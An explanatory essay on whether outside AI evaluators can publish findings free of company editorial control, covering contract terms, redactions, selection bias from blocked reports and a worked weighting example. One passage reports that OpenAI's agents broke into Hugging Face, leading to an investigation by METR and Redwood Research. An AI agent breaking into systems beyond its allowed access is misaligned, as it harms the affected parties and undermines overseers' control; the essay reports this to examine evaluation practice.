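Other developers can learn from an evaluation only if the evaluator is free to publish it. In September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI soon endorsed "editorial independence". In October, Reuters reported that both companies had been seeking significant control over what evaluators could publish. Two people familiar with the talks said that on 5 October the companies still wanted strict editorial control. By 8 October, according to one person, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have progressed.

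Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said the account did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, criteria and conclusions, and would decide what to publish. With new firms, Anthropic reserved the right to comment on and approve reports while the two sides got to know each other. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports. It redacts confidential information, and evaluators may disclose whether it made major redactions.

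An evaluator who works among a company's engineers could take valuable secrets to a competitor. But the facts the company most wants to protect can be the ones readers need to judge a model's risk. A contract that Reuters saw bars evaluators from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. More than 200 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, have signed a letter from evaluators asking for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. Australia plans to make frontier companies allow independent evaluation, but according to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), the government hasn't yet worked out how to balance scrutiny against commercial secrecy.

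One proposal would bar evaluators embedded at one laboratory from working at another at the same time. This would make leaks less likely, but it would also prevent the same people from examining two rival models side by side, which would best show them whether a difference in scores comes from the models or the tests.

Evaluators can face subtler pressure than a veto. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, METR and the non-profit Redwood Research planned a two-day investigation at OpenAI. It took six days over three visits, and the investigators received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps. OpenAI redacted some non-public information from their report. METR and Redwood stood by their findings, praised the access they eventually got, and said OpenAI's feedback had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. They also acknowledged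 that worry about deterring other companies from inviting outsiders in after an incident had influenced how they drafted and redacted the report.

If companies could block reports, the published ones would make models look safer than they are. Suppose evaluators complete ten evaluations and find serious problems in five, and companies block three of those five reports. Readers would see seven reports, two of them with serious problems, and a developer that used them as its baseline would underestimate how common such problems are.

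Redactions do less damage when evaluators disclose them. Larkhill, the small company, had good reason to move from 60 to 24 after reading an institute's estimate. If the institute says it had to remove the details of its elicitation, Larkhill might double the standard deviation it assigns to that estimate, from 10 to 20. Larkhill should then give the estimate a weight of about 0.7 instead of 0.9, and move only to 32.
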